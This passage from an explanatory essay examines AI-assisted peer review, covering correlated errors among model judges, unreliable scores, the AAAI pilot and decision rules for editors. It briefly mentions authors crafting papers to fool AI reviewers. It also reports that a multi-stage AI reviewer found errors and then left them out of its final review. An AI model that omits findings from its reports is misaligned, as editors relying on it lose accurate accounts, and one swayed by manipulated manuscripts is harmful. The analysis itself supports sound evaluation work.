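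For the same reason, agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the editor gives the 26 flagged papers to a second model with the same recall and false-alarm rate as the first. If the two models' mistakes were independent, the second would flag about 9.8 of the 14 flawed papers and 1.8 of the 12 sound ones, so 84% of the papers both models flagged would be flawed. But if the models learned from similar text and share many misconceptions, the second might flag 12 of the flawed papers and 8 of the sound ones. Then only 60% of the papers both models flagged would be flawed, slightly more than the 54% after one model.

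A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much a panel is worth. If the errors of *n* models have an average correlation of *r*, the panel carries about as much information as this many independent models:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten models with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.6 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this number above 5.

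Measured values are similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten model judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models from seven families were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent judges, and that the panel was not meaningfully better than its best member. Neither panel judged research papers, so the numbers for reviewing could be different.

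AI reviews of the same paper resemble one another more than human reviews do. In their ICML 2026 position paper, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues scored how similar reviews were in wording and meaning, with 1 meaning identical. For 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, human reviews of the same paper averaged 0.81 and AI reviews averaged 0.88. The AI reviewers also reused phrases across papers. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common human phrases appeared in fewer than 1%.

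The simulated reviewers all had the same instructions, which probably made their reviews more alike. Among real ICLR 2026 reviews, those labelled AI-generated were only slightly more similar to each other than the rest were (0.486 against 0.467). The similarity measure also can't distinguish two reviews that make the same point from two that use the same words. Still, an editor can safely give little weight to a question that would apply equally well to almost any paper.

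### Scores and recommendations

Many AI reviews end with a score, but that score is a poor guide to whether the paper is correct.

*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) compared human reviewers' scores with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. When five models judged papers from the title, keywords and abstract, the correlation with human scores was at most about 0.15. Nine models that read the full text gave average scores between 7.6 and 9.0 out of 10, scoring three to five points higher than the human reviewers did.

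These models' scores were within about one point of the human score on papers that people rated 7 or higher, but were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers they rated 3 or lower. Akella and colleagues conclude that the models do reasonably well on good papers. But a program that gave every paper an 8 would produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't show that the models recognised the good papers.

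Human reviewers don't agree much either, so a correlation of 0.15 is better than it sounds. Across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, Guo found a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. Newer models may do better. On 99 submissions, Claude Opus 5.5's ranking had a correlation of 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human. With so few papers, the difference could just about be due to chance. The conference will announce its decisions on 16 December 2026, and Guo has preregistered how he will test the models against them.

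Even a perfect correlation would show only that a model agrees with reviewers, who also score papers for importance and novelty. How high the scores are also depends heavily on the model. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), one model rated 7% of 150 papers "weak accept" or higher, and another rated 99% that highly. Guo found that Claude Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62% of 183 randomly chosen submissions, while Opus 5.5, released about seven months later, favoured accepting 10%, and no paper moved up with the newer model.

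Each version gave nearly the same verdicts when Guo asked again, so repeating a run would not have revealed the problem. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't close the gap. The two versions agreed much more on how papers ranked than on how many to accept. A conference that wants to use scores should therefore rank papers with a single version and set the cut-off by comparison with recent human decisions.

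One paper in Guo's audit, an award winner at ICML 2026, shows why flags are more useful than scores. Four models flagged the same discrepancy between its abstract and a later section, but they rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2 on a four-point scale. An editor could check the discrepancy in a few minutes but would have no way to check which rating was right.

### Papers written for a model to read

Baumann and colleagues also tested whether a change of style alone could raise a paper's score. They had a model rewrite 60 papers without adding experiments, for about 25 cents each. The AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Some rewrites added interpretations that the results did not support, so a paper could become less accurate while its score went up.

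Less than half a point is a small gain, and human referees probably like polished writing too. But polishing takes little effort, and the same rewrite worked on models from two companies, whereas flattering one human referee's taste may annoy the next. Authors seem to lose little by admitting limitations. When Guo deleted the statements of limitations from 21 papers, the models' rankings of those papers hardly changed.

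Authors can also deliberately design a paper to mislead a model but look ordinary to a person. Conferences generally forbid this and reject papers when they detect it. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026, *Science News*) reports that these tools remain vulnerable.

Manipulation does more damage to clean reports than to confirmed flags. If it halved the model's recall, 13 of the 81 unflagged papers in the example would be flawed, or 16% instead of 8%. But a valid counterexample that a person has checked remains valid whatever tricks the manuscript contains. An editor who suspects dishonesty should therefore give a favourable AI report almost no weight.

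### The AAAI pilot

The largest trial of AI reviews at a real conference took some precautions against this, including keeping its exact instructions secret. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe how the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence produced its automated reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar a paper. The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 and worked in steps:

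1. It converted each PDF to text, because GPT-5 had misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF.
2. It examined the paper in five stages, covering the problem and main argument, the presentation, the evaluations, the correctness of the mathematics and algorithms, and the significance. It could run Python code in the evaluation and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage.
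3. It combined the findings into a draft review, looked for unsupported claims in the draft, and revised it.

The reviews had clear labels and contained no scores or recommendations.

The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and senior committee members. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for accurately identifying technical errors. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors (by 0.22). About 54% found the AI reviews useful, and 20% did not.

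These ratings are opinions about accuracy, from people who chose to respond and knew which reviews came from AI. Nobody checked whether the technical errors they had in mind were real. Reviewers' answers suggest that the AI and human reviews raised different points, since 47% said the AI review found concerns that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it overlooked points that a human would probably have caught. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews were poor at judging novelty and significance. Others mentioned factual errors and misreadings.

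Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors planted in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 63.9% of them, and a single request to a model found 42.9%. The stage that looked for errors about significance found 53.3% of them, but only 44.8% appeared in the final review. The system had found some errors and then left them out while writing or revising the review. Anyone using a checker with several stages should keep the intermediate reports, because the final report can be clean even when an earlier stage found a problem.

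### From a flag to a decision

Because the AAAI reviews contained no recommendations, people had to decide what to do with the criticisms. Many researchers regard this as a sufficient safeguard, but the computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026) that people often rely too much on a system's output, particularly when they lack the time or expertise to check it. If the developers of a check can't explain what its result means, an ordinary reviewer is unlikely to know either.

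Hullman separates two uses of automated checks. One is to establish that a paper is what it claims to be, for example that its citations exist and its code produces the printed numbers. She thinks AI is well suited to this. The other is to judge a paper's scientific value from signs such as whether its result replicates, whether it survives changes to the analysis, or whether the authors registered their plans in advance. These signs are proxies and can mislead. If the test answers leaked into an AI method's training data, the method may beat its rivals in every replication even though the claim is false. A real effect may also fail to replicate because the new study was too small.

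She therefore wants developers to state what each signal is a proxy for, which decision it should inform, what has to be true for it to help, and when it will fail. She also wants them to consider how reviewers might misread it and how authors might adapt to it. In an example based on psychology studies, knowing whether a result had replicated helped to identify effects that were large compared with the noise, but not results that had the direction of the effect right.

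Baumann and colleagues would not let AI produce reviews until someone shows that it preserves a diversity of views and can't easily be gamed, and even then they would want further safeguards. Hullman replies that any such system can be gamed, because authors can tailor their papers to any rule that directs attention. In a blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, she writes that the relevant question is which assumptions and incentives a research community is willing to accept.

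The case for wider use rests mainly on the quality of recent AI reviews. King and Worthington compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Another AI model did most of the judging, though former journal editors also judged a sample. King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI reviews can help authors improve a paper, but thinks that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor.

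King and Worthington's result is a good reason to show AI reviews to authors and editors. But it doesn't resolve Hullman's objection, because an editor who receives five correct criticisms still needs to know whether any of them undermines the main claim.

There is little evidence yet on how AI help changes reviewers' decisions. Only 13.8% of reviewers and committee members in the AAAI survey said that the AI review had changed their view of a paper. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, in which allowing reviewers limited use of language models had almost no effect on scores or decisions. But 22.5% of surveyed reviewers in the group forbidden to use the models said they had used one anyway, which would have made any effect harder to see. NeurIPS is running an experiment that randomly assigns reviewers to work without a model,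 with a model and little guidance, or with a model and more structured guidance.

An editor's response to a flag should also depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Rejecting all 26 flagged papers in the first example would stop 14 flawed papers but lose 12 sound ones, which few journals would accept. Having a specialist check a paper does much less harm than rejecting a sound one. Suppose that publishing a serious error is 20 times as bad as using a specialist's time for one check, and that a check always finds the error. A check is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious error is above 5%.

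By that standard, the editor should check all 100 papers, because even the unflagged ones have an 8% chance of being flawed. In the group where only 5 papers in 100 are flawed, the editor should check the flagged papers, which have a 20% chance of being flawed, and can reasonably skip the unflagged ones, which have a 2% chance.
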